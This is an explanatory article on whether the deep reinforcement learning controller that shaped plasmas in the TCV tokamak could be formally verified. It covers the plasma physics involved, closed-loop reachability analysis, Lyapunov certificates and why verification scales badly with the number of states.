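# Could the TCV reinforcement-learned magnetic controller be formally verified?

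## What is the TCV controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), at EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, is a research tokamak, a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields. In February 2022, researchers at the centre and the AI company DeepMind reported in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) that a neural network had controlled the shape and position of TCV's plasmas. They trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error against a numerical score. On the real machine, the network set the voltages on all the control coils at once.

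Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system stays within stated limits in every situation that a model of the system allows. Chip makers and aircraft builders use it where testing leaves too much doubt. *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) argues for verifying any neural network in a tokamak's control system, because a control failure in a future fusion power plant could be dangerous and very expensive. The 2022 work on TCV included experiments but no proof.

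### The machine and its coils

Plasma is gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Fusion needs temperatures that no solid wall can withstand, so a tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma away from its walls. Toroidal field coils wrap around the ring and produce a strong field that runs the long way round it. A large electric current in the plasma adds a field that runs the short way round, so the combined field lines wind around the ring in helices.

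The controller works with another set of coils, the poloidal field coils, which are rings parallel to the plasma ring. According to De Tommasi (2018), in *Plasma Magnetic Control in Tokamak Devices*, these coils help to create the plasma and control its position and shape. They also drive the plasma current by induction, much as the primary winding of a transformer drives current in the secondary. A control system controls the fields indirectly, by commanding voltages that change the coil currents. The currents then produce the fields that confine and shape the plasma, as Pentland, Amorisco and colleagues (2026) explain in *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)*.

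TCV is a small machine with a vessel 1.50 m high and 0.512 m wide, whose centre line lies 0.88 m from the axis of the ring. Its coils can produce unusually varied plasma shapes. An experiment, called a shot or discharge, lasts up to three seconds, and the machine then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022).

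Elongation is the ratio of a plasma's height to its width. Triangularity measures how D-shaped its cross-section is, and it is negative when the D faces the other way. The boundary of a limited plasma touches the vessel wall. In a diverted plasma, the boundary passes through an X-point, where the poloidal field is zero, and escaping heat flows from there along "legs" to parts of the wall that can withstand it.

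### Why a tall plasma falls

Physicists elongate plasmas because a taller cross-section keeps its energy longer, as Cruz, Moret and colleagues (2015) note for TCV in *An Optimal Real-Time Controller for Vertical Plasma Stabilization*. Elongation also raises the plasma current a machine can reach, according to Kumar, Clauser and Golfinopoulos (2026) in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*. However, an elongated plasma does not stay at its height without control.

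De Tommasi explains this with three current-carrying rings on a common axis. The top and bottom rings represent fixed coils, and the middle ring represents the plasma, which can slide up and down. Currents in the same direction attract each other, and opposite currents repel. If the coil currents run opposite to the plasma current, the coils squeeze the plasma into a round cross-section, and the upper coil pushes the plasma back down harder if it drifts upward. If the coil currents run in the same direction as the plasma current, the coils stretch the plasma into a tall cross-section. A plasma that drifts upward then gets closer to the upper coil, which pulls it harder, so the midpoint is an unstable equilibrium.

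Near that point the displacement grows exponentially,

$$z(t) = z_0\, e^{\gamma t},$$

where $z_0$ is the initial displacement and $\gamma$ the vertical instability growth rate. The metal of the vessel slows the process, since a moving plasma induces currents in it whose field opposes the motion. Without this passive brake, De Tommasi writes, no feedback system could stabilise the plasma at all. With it, the growth time $1/\gamma$ becomes long enough for electronics and power supplies to react. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, close to the highest that the 2022 experiments reached, the displacement multiplies by $e$, about 2.7, every 0.7 milliseconds.

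### How engineers normally control a plasma

Conventional magnetic control starts before the shot. Engineers choose a plasma shape and look for coil currents that hold a plasma of that shape in force balance. This is the inverse Grad–Shafranov problem (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026, *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*). The answer depends on how current and pressure are spread inside the plasma, which nobody knows exactly in advance, so the real plasma comes out somewhat different from the plan.

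Feedback loops correct the difference during the shot. Separate controllers handle the vertical position, the radial position and the plasma current. Each is typically a PID controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Designers must keep the loops from disturbing one another. Many machines add an outer loop for the shape. No instrument measures the plasma's outline directly, so this loop relies on equilibrium reconstruction, a calculation that finds the plasma equilibrium most consistent with the magnetic measurements. At TCV, the LIUQE code does this calculation.

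The arrangement works well, but each new plasma shape takes expert time. Engineers design the loops using linear models of the plasma near a chosen equilibrium, so they can calculate whether the closed loop is stable. If every eigenvalue of the closed loop has a negative real part, small disturbances die out. Engineers can also calculate how much extra gain or delay the loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. These calculations give limited guarantees, which hold only near the equilibrium and only as far as the linear model is right. These guarantees do not carry over to a neural network that replaces the whole structure.

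### The learned controller

The network that runs on TCV takes in 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux from wire loops, 38 of the local field from probes, 19 coil currents, and one redundant reading of the difference in current between the ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current. It also receives the targets for the plasma current, boundary points and X-points, which the experimenters fixed before the shot. Every 0.1 milliseconds (10 kHz), it outputs 19 voltage commands, one for each coil circuit, without a separate reconstruction step.

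Degrave and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which two neural networks train together. The actor turns measurements and targets into voltages. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action, and training shifts the actor's weights towards actions with higher estimates. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 at each step that combines the errors in current, shape and position, and a run that breaks a limit ends early with a large penalty. Formally the method looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum

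$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_d^{\,t}\, r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma_d = 0.99$ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.1 milliseconds a step, rewards more than a few hundredths of a second ahead hardly count. The critic has 718,337 parameters and stays behind after training. The actor has 266,280, few enough for TCV's control computer to evaluate it within 50 microseconds, the half of each cycle that is free for the control algorithm.

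All training took place in FGE, a simulator from EPFL that computes how the plasma and the currents around it evolve. Five thousand copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days. At the start of every simulated run, the software drew new values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution from ranges that the team took from experimental data. The actor did not receive these values, so it had to work for all of them. The team also modelled sensor noise, delays and offsets in the power supplies.

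On TCV, a traditional controller forms the plasma and holds it until a set time, called the handover, when the network takes over with the weights it had at the end of training. In a later talk, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) recalled that deployment "mostly just worked", though the team had first needed several rounds of reward design and upgrades to the simulator.

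### What the 2022 shots showed

In the basic demonstration, one network controlled the plasma through the stages of a whole discharge. It stabilised the plasma current at 110 kA, then raised it to 150 kA and increased the elongation from 1.24 to 1.44, which brought the growth rate to 150 Hz. It then moved the plasma by 10 cm, diverted it, returned it to its starting condition and reduced the current to 70 kA. The team's tolerances were 5 kA for the current and 2 cm for the shape. Between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm.

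Further shots went after shapes that plasma physicists study for their own sake, with a newly trained network for each:

| Plasma | What the shot involved | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High elongation | Elongation 1.9, growth rate about 1.4 kHz | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape | Neutral-beam heating and a transition to H-mode | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | Triangularity −0.8, X-points at both corners | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
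| Snowflake | Two X-points moved from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

ITER is the large international tokamak under construction in France. H-mode is a state in which the plasma holds its energy much better, and entering it changes the plasma's properties while the controller is running. The snowflake configuration spreads escaping heat over several places on the wall. Its X-points followed their moving targets with an error of 3.7 cm, which was larger than the error for the plasma's outline.

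In the last experiment, the network controlled two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, a first for TCV. It held both of these "droplets", as the team called them, for the full 200 milliseconds of its control window while raising the current in each.

The centimetre figures are differences between the target and the outline that LIUQE reconstructed after the shot. Such reconstructions typically agree with the visible edge of the plasma to about 1 cm, so an error of 0.75 cm is about as small as the method can resolve. LIUQE also supplied the starting states for the simulated training runs, so it is not an entirely independent check on the controller.

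Some quantities kept a steady offset from their targets. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) sought to reduce this offset and the training time, and reported up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists magnetic control by reinforcement learning on four more tokamaks: DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U.

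### Open loop and closed loop

Neural network verification can be open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop verification proves a property of the network's outputs over a set of inputs, but does not cover the effects of those outputs. A standard example, given in the entry for the verification tool CORA in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), is a proof that an image classifier still gives the right label when the image is noisy. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the trajectories that a neural network controller and the system it controls, called the plant, produce together. For TCV, the plant is the plasma with its coils, vessel, power supplies and sensors.

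A thermostat shows the difference with a single variable, the room temperature $T$. Suppose the thermostat reads $T$ once a minute and switches the heater on if the reading is below 20 °C and off otherwise. Between readings, the room warms by 0.5 to 1.0 degrees with the heater on and cools by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees with it off, depending on the weather. The room starts between 18 and 22 degrees and should stay between 15 and 25, the usual requirement in the thermostat example of *HyLTL* (2013), a paper on a logic for systems that mix switching with continuous change.

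"For every reading from 10 to 19 degrees, the output is *on*" is an open-loop statement, which one can prove from the thermostat's wiring alone. "The temperature stays between 15 and 25 degrees" is a closed-loop statement, and proving it also requires knowing how the room heats and cools.

To prove it, one works out the reachable set, which contains every temperature that the room can have at a given time, from any allowed start and in any allowed weather. Splitting the starting range at the switching point gives, after one minute,

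$$[18, 20) \to [18.5, 21.0), \qquad [20, 22] \to [19.5, 21.8].$$

Together these make up the interval from 18.5 to 21.8. It lies inside the starting range, so the same argument applies to every later minute, and no reading will ever fall outside 18 to 22 degrees. This short calculation covers infinitely many temperature histories, including those nobody would have thought to test.

### Over-approximation and soundness

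A neural network has no single switching point at which to split, and finding the exact set of outputs it can produce over a range of inputs (the reachable set) usually takes too much computation. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes how *closed-loop* tools carry this set forward in time and check whether it ever touches the unsafe set, the states that must not occur. If the over-approximation never touches the unsafe set, the reachable set doesn't either.

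The cost is that a tool can fail to prove something true. Suppose a crude tool does not split the thermostat's range and only knows that the heater is either on or off. Each minute the temperature may then change by anything from −0.5 to +1.0 degrees, and the computed interval grows:

$$[18, 22] \to [17.5, 23] \to [17, 24] \to [16.5, 25] \to [16, 26].$$

After four minutes the computed temperature range passes the 25-degree limit, so the tool cannot prove that the room is safe, even though it is. This kind of error troubled early closed-loop methods that combined a network verifier with a tool for ordinary dynamical systems, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

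The remedy for loose bounds is often to split the region into smaller pieces, as in the calculation by hand. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that computes a box guaranteed to contain the next state of a closed loop. If the bounds are too loose to settle whether a condition holds over a region, the verifier splits the region and checks each piece. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and the crude thermostat tool would have had to return "unknown".

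A verification method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it was given. A sound method may return "unknown" any number of times, but it must never return "verified" wrongly. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the model matches the real system. If someone opens a window in winter, so that the room can lose up to 0.4 degrees a minute even with the heater on, a room at 18 degrees can fall below 15 within eight minutes. The open-loop statement about the thermostat is still true. The closed-loop proof is also still correct, but it applies only to a room with the window shut.

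### Why good shots are not a proof

The TCV network issues 10,000 sets of commands per second, but each shot follows only one trajectory, with one starting state, one plasma and one sequence of disturbances. Degrave and colleagues report one direct check of repeatability, in which they ran the controller for the H-mode experiment once without heating and once with it. The two shots went similarly until the heating came on, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

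Even if twenty independent shots under the same conditions all succeed, the usual 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 14%. That bound applies only to those conditions.

Simulation allows far more tests, but they still can't cover every case. Adishchev and colleagues tried a learned controller for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, on 1,024 simulated scenarios spread evenly over 11 target quantities. Below 300 kA it formed a diverted plasma in at least 98% of cases, and between 300 and 350 kA in only 59%. The team found this weak region because it was large, but they could easily have missed a small one. Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values of the 11 quantities would alone take 2,048 runs, twice as many as they made. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, an annual comparison of closed-loop verification tools, describe how one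 tool, CORA, sensibly combines simulation with proof. It first simulates random runs to look for a violation, and if it finds none it attempts a proof, because simulations "are not sound", meaning that they can miss violations.

The experiments do test the real machine, including behaviour that a model may omit. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when a coil current changes direction. A proof from a model without that behaviour would not cover the real machine, whereas any shot on TCV includes it. The 2022 results are thus good evidence that the simulator resembles the machine closely enough for training. The results do not show that the network is safe from every starting state or against every disturbance, and Degrave and colleagues do not claim that it is. They write that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", the sudden losses of confinement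 that can damage a large machine. They say that any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions should keep a simpler fallback controller or an interlock in place during experiments.

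## What would a proof about this controller have to state?

A closed-loop claim about TCV has the same form as the one about the thermostat, but more parts. Let $x_k$ be the state of the plant at control step $k$, which means the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma. Let $p$ stand for properties of the plasma and power supplies that the network cannot see, $d_k$ for the noise on the measurements, and $r_k$ for the targets. Leaving out delays, the closed loop is

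$$u_k = \pi\big(h(x_k, p) + d_k,\; r_k\big), \qquad x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, p).$$

The function $h$ gives the measurements that belong to a state, $\pi$ is the actor, $u_k$ holds the 19 voltages, and $F$ advances the plant by 0.1 milliseconds. The claim to prove is then

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall p \in P,\ \forall d_0,\dots,d_{N-1} \in D:\quad (x_k, u_k) \in S_k \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,N-1.$$

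In words, the proof would have to state that for every starting state in $X_0$, every combination of hidden properties in $P$ and every sequence of noise from $D$, the state and the commands stay inside the safe set $S_k$ at each of the $N$ steps. The safe set depends on the step $k$ because the targets move during the shot.

Degrave and colleagues did not write down such a statement, but to train the network they had to decide where simulated runs start, what varies between runs, and when a run has failed. These decisions give a first candidate for each set.

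### Starting states and targets

The team reconstructed an equilibrium at the handover time from an earlier TCV shot and started every simulated run of a single plasma from it, so $X_0$ was a single point in training. For the droplets, the team varied the starting currents in the ohmic coils.

A proof from a single point would cover practically no real shot, because the traditional controller never hands over exactly the same plasma twice. $X_0$ therefore needs a width in every direction. The spread of handover states in past shots, plus an allowance for reconstruction error, would be a sensible basis for that width. The network never trained on such a region, so a verifier might find failures there that training did not reveal. Tracey and colleagues later started some training runs in the middle of the shot to save time, but this added only a few starting points, not a region.

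The targets are simpler. The team compiled them into the same program as the network, so $r_k$ is a fixed table and a proof would cover one planned shot. The network's behaviour depends on this table, so a proof for one set of targets does not carry over to another. When Tracey and colleagues moved the target shape down by 2 cm in simulation without retraining, the score fell only from 98.5 to 97.3 out of 100. With a shift of 20 cm it fell to 33.5, and the network failed to divert the plasma. The statement could include a range of targets, but the proof would then have to cover every shot plan in that range.

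The number of steps in the statement also comes from training, where a simulated run lasted one second (10,000 steps), or 0.2 seconds for the droplets. The statement leaves out the randomness added to the network's actions during training, because the deployed network always outputs the mean action.

### Plasma properties as a set

Three hidden properties of the plasma varied between training runs. The plasma resistance $R_p$ determines the voltage needed to sustain the plasma current. The normalised pressure $\beta_p$ is the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure. The safety factor is the number of times a field line goes round the ring the long way for each turn the short way. Its value on the plasma's axis, $q_A$, sets how strongly the current concentrates in the centre.

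The team drew each value independently from its range, using a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. This makes a convenient set for a proof, a box with three sides:

$$P = [R_p^{\min}, R_p^{\max}] \times [\beta_p^{\min}, \beta_p^{\max}] \times [q_A^{\min}, q_A^{\max}].$$

The power supplies add one more hidden property for each coil, a voltage offset that the team drew anew for each run. A proof would have to cover every combination of values in the allowed ranges, however unlikely, including the highest resistance with the lowest pressure.

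The proof applies only to shots that fall inside the box, and a real shot may not. One controller that Tracey and colleagues ran on TCV had a shape error of 0.18 cm in simulation but 0.86 cm on the machine, worse than the 0.70 cm of a controller that had done less well in simulation. They suspect that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which describes a learned controller for an American tokamak, treats the randomised ranges as the domain in which a controller is robust, and reports less precise control outside it. A wider box would include more real plasmas, but the claim would be harder to prove and more likely to be false.

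The simulator held $R_p$, $\beta_p$ and $q_A$ constant throughout each run, which Tracey and colleagues call a simplification. In a real plasma they change, for example when heating starts. A proof for constant values does not cover changing ones, even if they never leave the box. A small artificial system shows why. Its state is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$, and a hidden setting determines whether a step turns the pair into $(2b, 0)$ or $(0, 2a)$. If either setting is held constant, the state reaches $(0, 0)$ after two steps. If the setting alternates, $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, then $(0, 4)$, then $(8, 0)$, and the state grows without limit.

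Letting $p$ jump anywhere in $P$ at every step would close this gap, but it would also include plasmas whose pressure swings from one extreme to the other ten thousand times a second. A limit on how fast each property can change would be more realistic. The 2022 training set-up contains no such limit, so it would have to come from measurements. The shot with neutral-beam heating is encouraging, since the controller held the plasma while $\beta_p$ rose to 1.12, but it followed only one path through $P$.

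### Noise needs a cut-off

The team modelled sensor noise as Gaussian, with a size that they measured while a plasma was steady, and the simulator drew new noise at every step. A Gaussian distribution has no largest value. If $D$ contains every possible value, it contains readings so wrong that no controller could cope, and the claim is false for any network. A worst-case proof therefore needs a cut-off, and the cut-off has to take account of how many readings there are in a shot. With 92 measurements and 10,000 steps, one second of control uses 920,000 readings. If the noise on each is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tail of the distribution gives these expected numbers:

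| Cut-off | Readings beyond it in one second |
|---|---|
| $3\sigma$ | about 2,500 |
| $5\sigma$ | about 0.5 |
| $6\sigma$ | about 0.002 |

At $6\sigma$, about one shot in 550 would contain a reading outside the set. The guarantee would then hold with probability of about 99.8% per shot, provided that the noise is Gaussian that far out. Nobody can check this from a steady phase of a few shots.

The shape of the noise set matters too. A box that allows $6\sigma$ on every sensor allows all 92 sensors to be off by $6\sigma$ at once, in the most harmful directions, for the whole shot. Such noise would act like a large systematic fault, whereas random noise mostly averages out. In units of $\sigma$, the corner of the box lies $6\sqrt{92} \approx 58$ from the centre, while a typical noise vector has length $\sqrt{92} \approx 10$. A ball of radius about 13.5 contains the noise with the same probability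 and leaves out the corners, but it still allows the noise to push in the same harmful direction at every step. The alternative is to give up the worst-case guarantee and prove that the trajectory stays safe with some stated probability, which needs different tools.

In the 2022 model, sensor noise is the only thing that varies at random from one step to the next. An H-mode plasma is also disturbed by edge-localised modes, which are sudden bursts of energy and particles from its edge. A proof that covers them would need to include a second disturbance, acting on the plasma itself, and an upper bound on its strength.

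### The limits that stopped a simulated run

The termination conditions, which ended a simulated run early, are the closest thing to a safe set in the 2022 work. Degrave and colleagues name limits on the coil currents and on the safety factor at the plasma's edge. Plasmas with an edge safety factor below 2 are prone to a fast instability that usually ends in a disruption. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022), a talk by one of the lead authors, also mentions the plasma being too far from its target and the simulator's solver failing to converge.

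A proof has to treat these conditions differently. A coil-current limit protects hardware and translates directly into an inequality on $x_k$. A limit on the edge safety factor is also an inequality, but computing the factor requires the full equilibrium. When the solver fails to converge, the plasma may or may not have an equilibrium at that point. A proof needs $F$ to be defined on every state the loop can reach, so the prover would first have to show that an equilibrium exists at each of those states. The team also ended runs that entered regions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. $S_k$ should include the condition that the state stays out of those regions, because the model can't be trusted there.

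Termination limits are usually much looser than the accuracy that experimenters want. For EAST, Adishchev and colleagues stop a run if the edge safety factor falls below 2, the plasma current is more than 50 kA from its target, or a boundary point is more than 0.2 m from its target. The last two limits are ten times the TCV team's tolerances. TCV's vessel is only about half a metre wide, so a proof with a 0.2 m tolerance would be nearly useless there.

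### Four claims of increasing difficulty

The same statement can thus express very different guarantees, depending on $S_k$.

| Claim | Condition at every step | What the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commands stay within limits | Each of the 19 voltages is within its supply's range | The network alone |
| The plasma stays vertically stable | The plasma's height stays within a fixed distance of its target | Network and plant |
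| Current and shape stay on target | Current within 5 kA, all boundary points within 2 cm | Network and plant, with tight bounds |
| No disruption occurs | No condition on $x_k$ expresses it fully | Physics missing from the simulator |

**Commands.** According to Felici's list of reward components, TCV's training penalized excessive voltages, but a penalty does not rule them out. The network's first layer ends in a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes 256 numbers into the range from −1 to 1 whatever the sensors read. The voltages are therefore always finite, and anyone with the weights can calculate a bound. If that bound is too high, engineers can clip the output. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a similar rule for the Chinese machine HL-3, whose control system clips any command that changes by more than 20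 volts per millisecond. Clipping guarantees that limit, but it does little to show that the controller can hold the plasma, since a network that always commanded zero volts would also satisfy the limit and would lose the plasma. Even proving that coil currents stay within their limits requires a model of the plant, because an allowed voltage can push a current out of range if it lasts long enough.

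**Vertical stability** is harder for some targets than for others. When the TCV team asked only for a steady position and current, the network produced a plasma of low elongation, which has no vertical instability, without being told to. At the highest growth rate of the 2022 shots, an uncorrected displacement doubles in about five control steps. Good results in simulation do not guarantee stability on the machine. Tracey and colleagues trained a snowflake controller that placed the X-points to within 0.27 cm in simulation. On TCV it brought them to the planned distance, but then the plasma began to oscillate vertically, the active X-point switched back and forth, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after handover.

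**Accuracy.** A proof that the plasma's whole outline stays within 2 cm of its target would also prove vertical stability. The published errors are root-mean-square averages, but a proof would have to bound the largest error. With a root-mean-square error of 0.75 cm, up to 14% of the individual errors could exceed 2 cm. The statement would also need to allow a settling time after each change of target, since no controller can follow a jump instantly. Steady offsets use up part of the tolerance. In the 2023 talk, Tracey listed "no certainty of zero steady-state errors" under external disturbances as a drawback compared with traditional controllers that have an integral term.

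**Disruptions.** The simulator treats the plasma as symmetric around the ring and always in force balance. It does not calculate how heat and current spread inside the plasma, but takes their profiles from a few prescribed numbers. Many disruptions start with effects this leaves out, such as instabilities that break the symmetry, or a plasma edge that cools because the density is too high. Physicists have no single theory that covers all the causes. A simulated plasma can hit the wall, and its edge safety factor can drop too low, but the simulator omits most other routes to a disruption. A proof that no simulated trajectory disrupts would therefore hold largely because of these omissions.

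### What the authors claim, and what a power plant may need

Degrave and colleagues trained their controllers to avoid terminations that correspond to disruption criteria, but they do not claim to guarantee that the controllers will avoid them, so they recommend a fallback or interlock. They leave measuring robustness "through analysis of the non-linear dynamics" to future work and cite three earlier approaches. Martin Riedmiller, the last author of the TCV paper, helped to develop the oldest, a 1997 method for analysing neural controllers.

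*Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* argues for the higher standard of verified control in power plants, but its proofs are far from that goal. They are open-loop and concern a network with three hidden layers of 20 units that predicts magnetic flux.

The two positions are compatible, because TCV is a research machine that survives disruptions and a power plant might not. They differ on where the assurance should come from. Engineers could prove only the fallback and the switch if the fallback reliably takes over in time, but the proof has to include the network if a fast instability leaves no time to switch. Neither proof would protect a plant from disruptions that magnetic control cannot prevent.

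## How large a neural control loop can be verified today?

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP comparison, the largest plant for which a tool proved the full claim is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its network has 192 hidden neurons and issues 50 commands in five seconds. TCV's plant has 19 coil currents, plus the states of the vessel and the plasma, and its network issues 10,000 commands per second.

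The size of that gap depends on how the computation needed for a proof grows, which differs between the two main methods. Set propagation follows the reachable set through time, as the thermostat calculation did. Certificate methods look for a function of the state that rules out unsafe behaviour, without having to follow trajectories.

### Following a set through the loop

Set propagation starts with the set of allowed starting states and repeats two steps for every control step:

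1. **Bound the network.** Given a set $X_k$ that contains every state possible at step $k$, the tool computes a set that contains every command the network could issue from there.
2. **Advance the plant.** The command stays constant until the next control step. The tool solves the plant's equations for all these states and commands at once and encloses the results in a new set $X_{k+1}$.

The tool also has to check that the plant stays out of the unsafe set between control steps.

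The difficulty lies in combining the two steps. Suppose a plant has one state variable that follows $x_{k+1} = 1.5\,x_k + u_k$, and the controller commands $u_k = -x_k$. The plant is unstable on its own, but with the controller $x$ halves at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the command also lies between −1 and 1. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to include the case $x = 1$, $u = 1$, even though the controller commands $u = -1$ when $x = 1$. It therefore computes a range of −2.5 to 2.5 for the next state, and the computed range grows at every step while the real one shrinks.

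A useful tool must therefore record how the command depends on the state, and the main ways of representing sets differ in how they do this.

**Linear bound propagation** replaces each neuron with a pair of straight lines. A ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is its input. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the output is never below 0 and never above $(z+1)/2$. By substituting such lines layer by layer, the tool obtains linear functions of the network's input that enclose each output:

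$$A_{\text{low}}\,x + b_{\text{low}} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; A_{\text{up}}\,x + b_{\text{up}}.$$

For a network that imitates the controller above, the result might be that $u$ lies within 0.1 of $-x$. The next state is then within 0.1 of $0.5x$, so it lies between −0.6 and 0.6. This bound is slightly loose, but the set of possible states still shrinks.

**Zonotopes** describe a set by a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, each multiplied by a factor $\xi_i$ that can take any value from −1 to 1:

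$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_i \xi_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

The state and command can share factors. In the example, $x = \xi_1$ and $u = -\xi_1 + 0.1\,\xi_2$, so the next state is $0.5\,\xi_1 + 0.1\,\xi_2$, with the same range as before. When the plant is linear, the tool multiplies each vector by a matrix, which is exact and takes little computation even for plants with many states. For nonlinear operations, the tool adds new vectors to cover the error. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of factors such as $\xi_1\xi_2$, so they can describe curved sets.

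**Taylor models** combine a polynomial with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, $\sin x$ differs from $x - x^3/6$ by at most 0.0084. Tools use Taylor models mostly for the plant, because they can expand the solution of a differential equation as a polynomial in time and the starting state.

Splitting the starting region can tighten bounds that are still too loose, but the number of pieces multiplies with each direction the tool splits along.

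### Certificates

A certificate avoids the repetition over time. The thermostat argument was already a simple one, because checking a single minute settled every later minute.

A Lyapunov function $V$ generalises this idea. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory, much as the energy of a pendulum with friction decreases until the pendulum hangs still. If $V$ decreases everywhere in the region where $V(x) \le c$, no trajectory that starts there can leave. A barrier function proves safety but not convergence. It is negative or zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and no trajectory can take it from negative or zero to positive.

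In the notation for TCV, with fixed targets $r$, a Lyapunov function would have to satisfy

$$V\big(F(x,\, \pi(h(x,p)+d,\, r),\, p)\big) < V(x)$$

for every state $x$ in the region except those very close to the target, for every plasma $p$ in $P$ and for all noise $d$ in $D$. With noise, the state can't settle exactly, so the function only has to decrease until the state is near the target. The inequality involves a single step of the loop, and if it holds everywhere, it covers a shot of any length. Moving targets would require a function that changes with time.

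Nobody knows a general method for finding $V$, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as $V$. Training checks the inequality only at sample points, so a verifier must then check it everywhere.

The usual method is branch and bound. To show that a function $\Phi$ is positive throughout a box, the verifier evaluates $\Phi$ at the centre and uses a known limit $K$ on how steeply $\Phi$ can change. If the distance from the centre to a corner is $\rho$, then $\Phi$ is at least $\Phi(\text{centre}) - K\rho$ everywhere in the box. If this number is positive, the box is verified. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the test on each half.

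### Why the number of boxes explodes

Suppose the region is a cube with sides of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, and $\Phi$ exceeds zero by only a small margin $\delta$. A smaller cube with sides of length $a$ has $\rho = a\sqrt{n}/2$, so the test is certain to succeed only when $a \le 2\delta/(K\sqrt{n})$. Filling the region with cubes of that size takes

$$\left(\frac{K\sqrt{n}}{2\delta}\right)^{n}$$

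of them. The number of states appears in the exponent because the verifier has to make the boxes narrower in every direction.

A better bound uses the slope of $\Phi$ at the centre and a limit $H$ on its curvature. The error then shrinks with the square of the box size, and the count falls to $\left(nH/4\delta\right)^{n/2}$. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove worst-case limits of both forms for their algorithm. With $K = H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formulas give:

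| States | Boxes, using the steepness limit | Boxes, using the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 8 | 1.6 billion | 160,000 |
| 19 | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{15}$ |

In practice the margin is wide in much of the region, so large boxes are enough there. But even the better bound only halves the exponent.

The run times that Wei and colleagues measured show the same trend. They trained a Lyapunov function and a controller together for six simulated systems with bounded disturbances, and then verified both on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor. The slowest check was usually whether the function decreases:

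| System | States | Time to verify the decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 8 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

Going from four states to six multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. The systems also differ in other ways, so the exact factors are only a rough guide to how the time grows with the number of states. Still, if every two further states multiplied the time by another 38, a 20-state system would take about three million years.

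Older tools did worse on the same problems. The solver dReal timed out after four hours on the cart-pole, and alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, stopped with an error on the robot arm. The developers of the new method made these comparisons themselves and had to reformulate some of the conditions for alpha-beta-CROWN.

The cart-pole certificate also protects only 5.4% of the state space under study, though that is more than the 0.2% that a classical linear design protects. The controllers are tiny, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons for the robot arm, and Wei and colleagues limited their steepness during training to make the proof easier. TCV's actor, by contrast, was finished before anyone looked for a certificate. Wei and colleagues name the number of states as the open obstacle for large systems, and suggest reducing the dimension or splitting a system into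 weakly connected parts.

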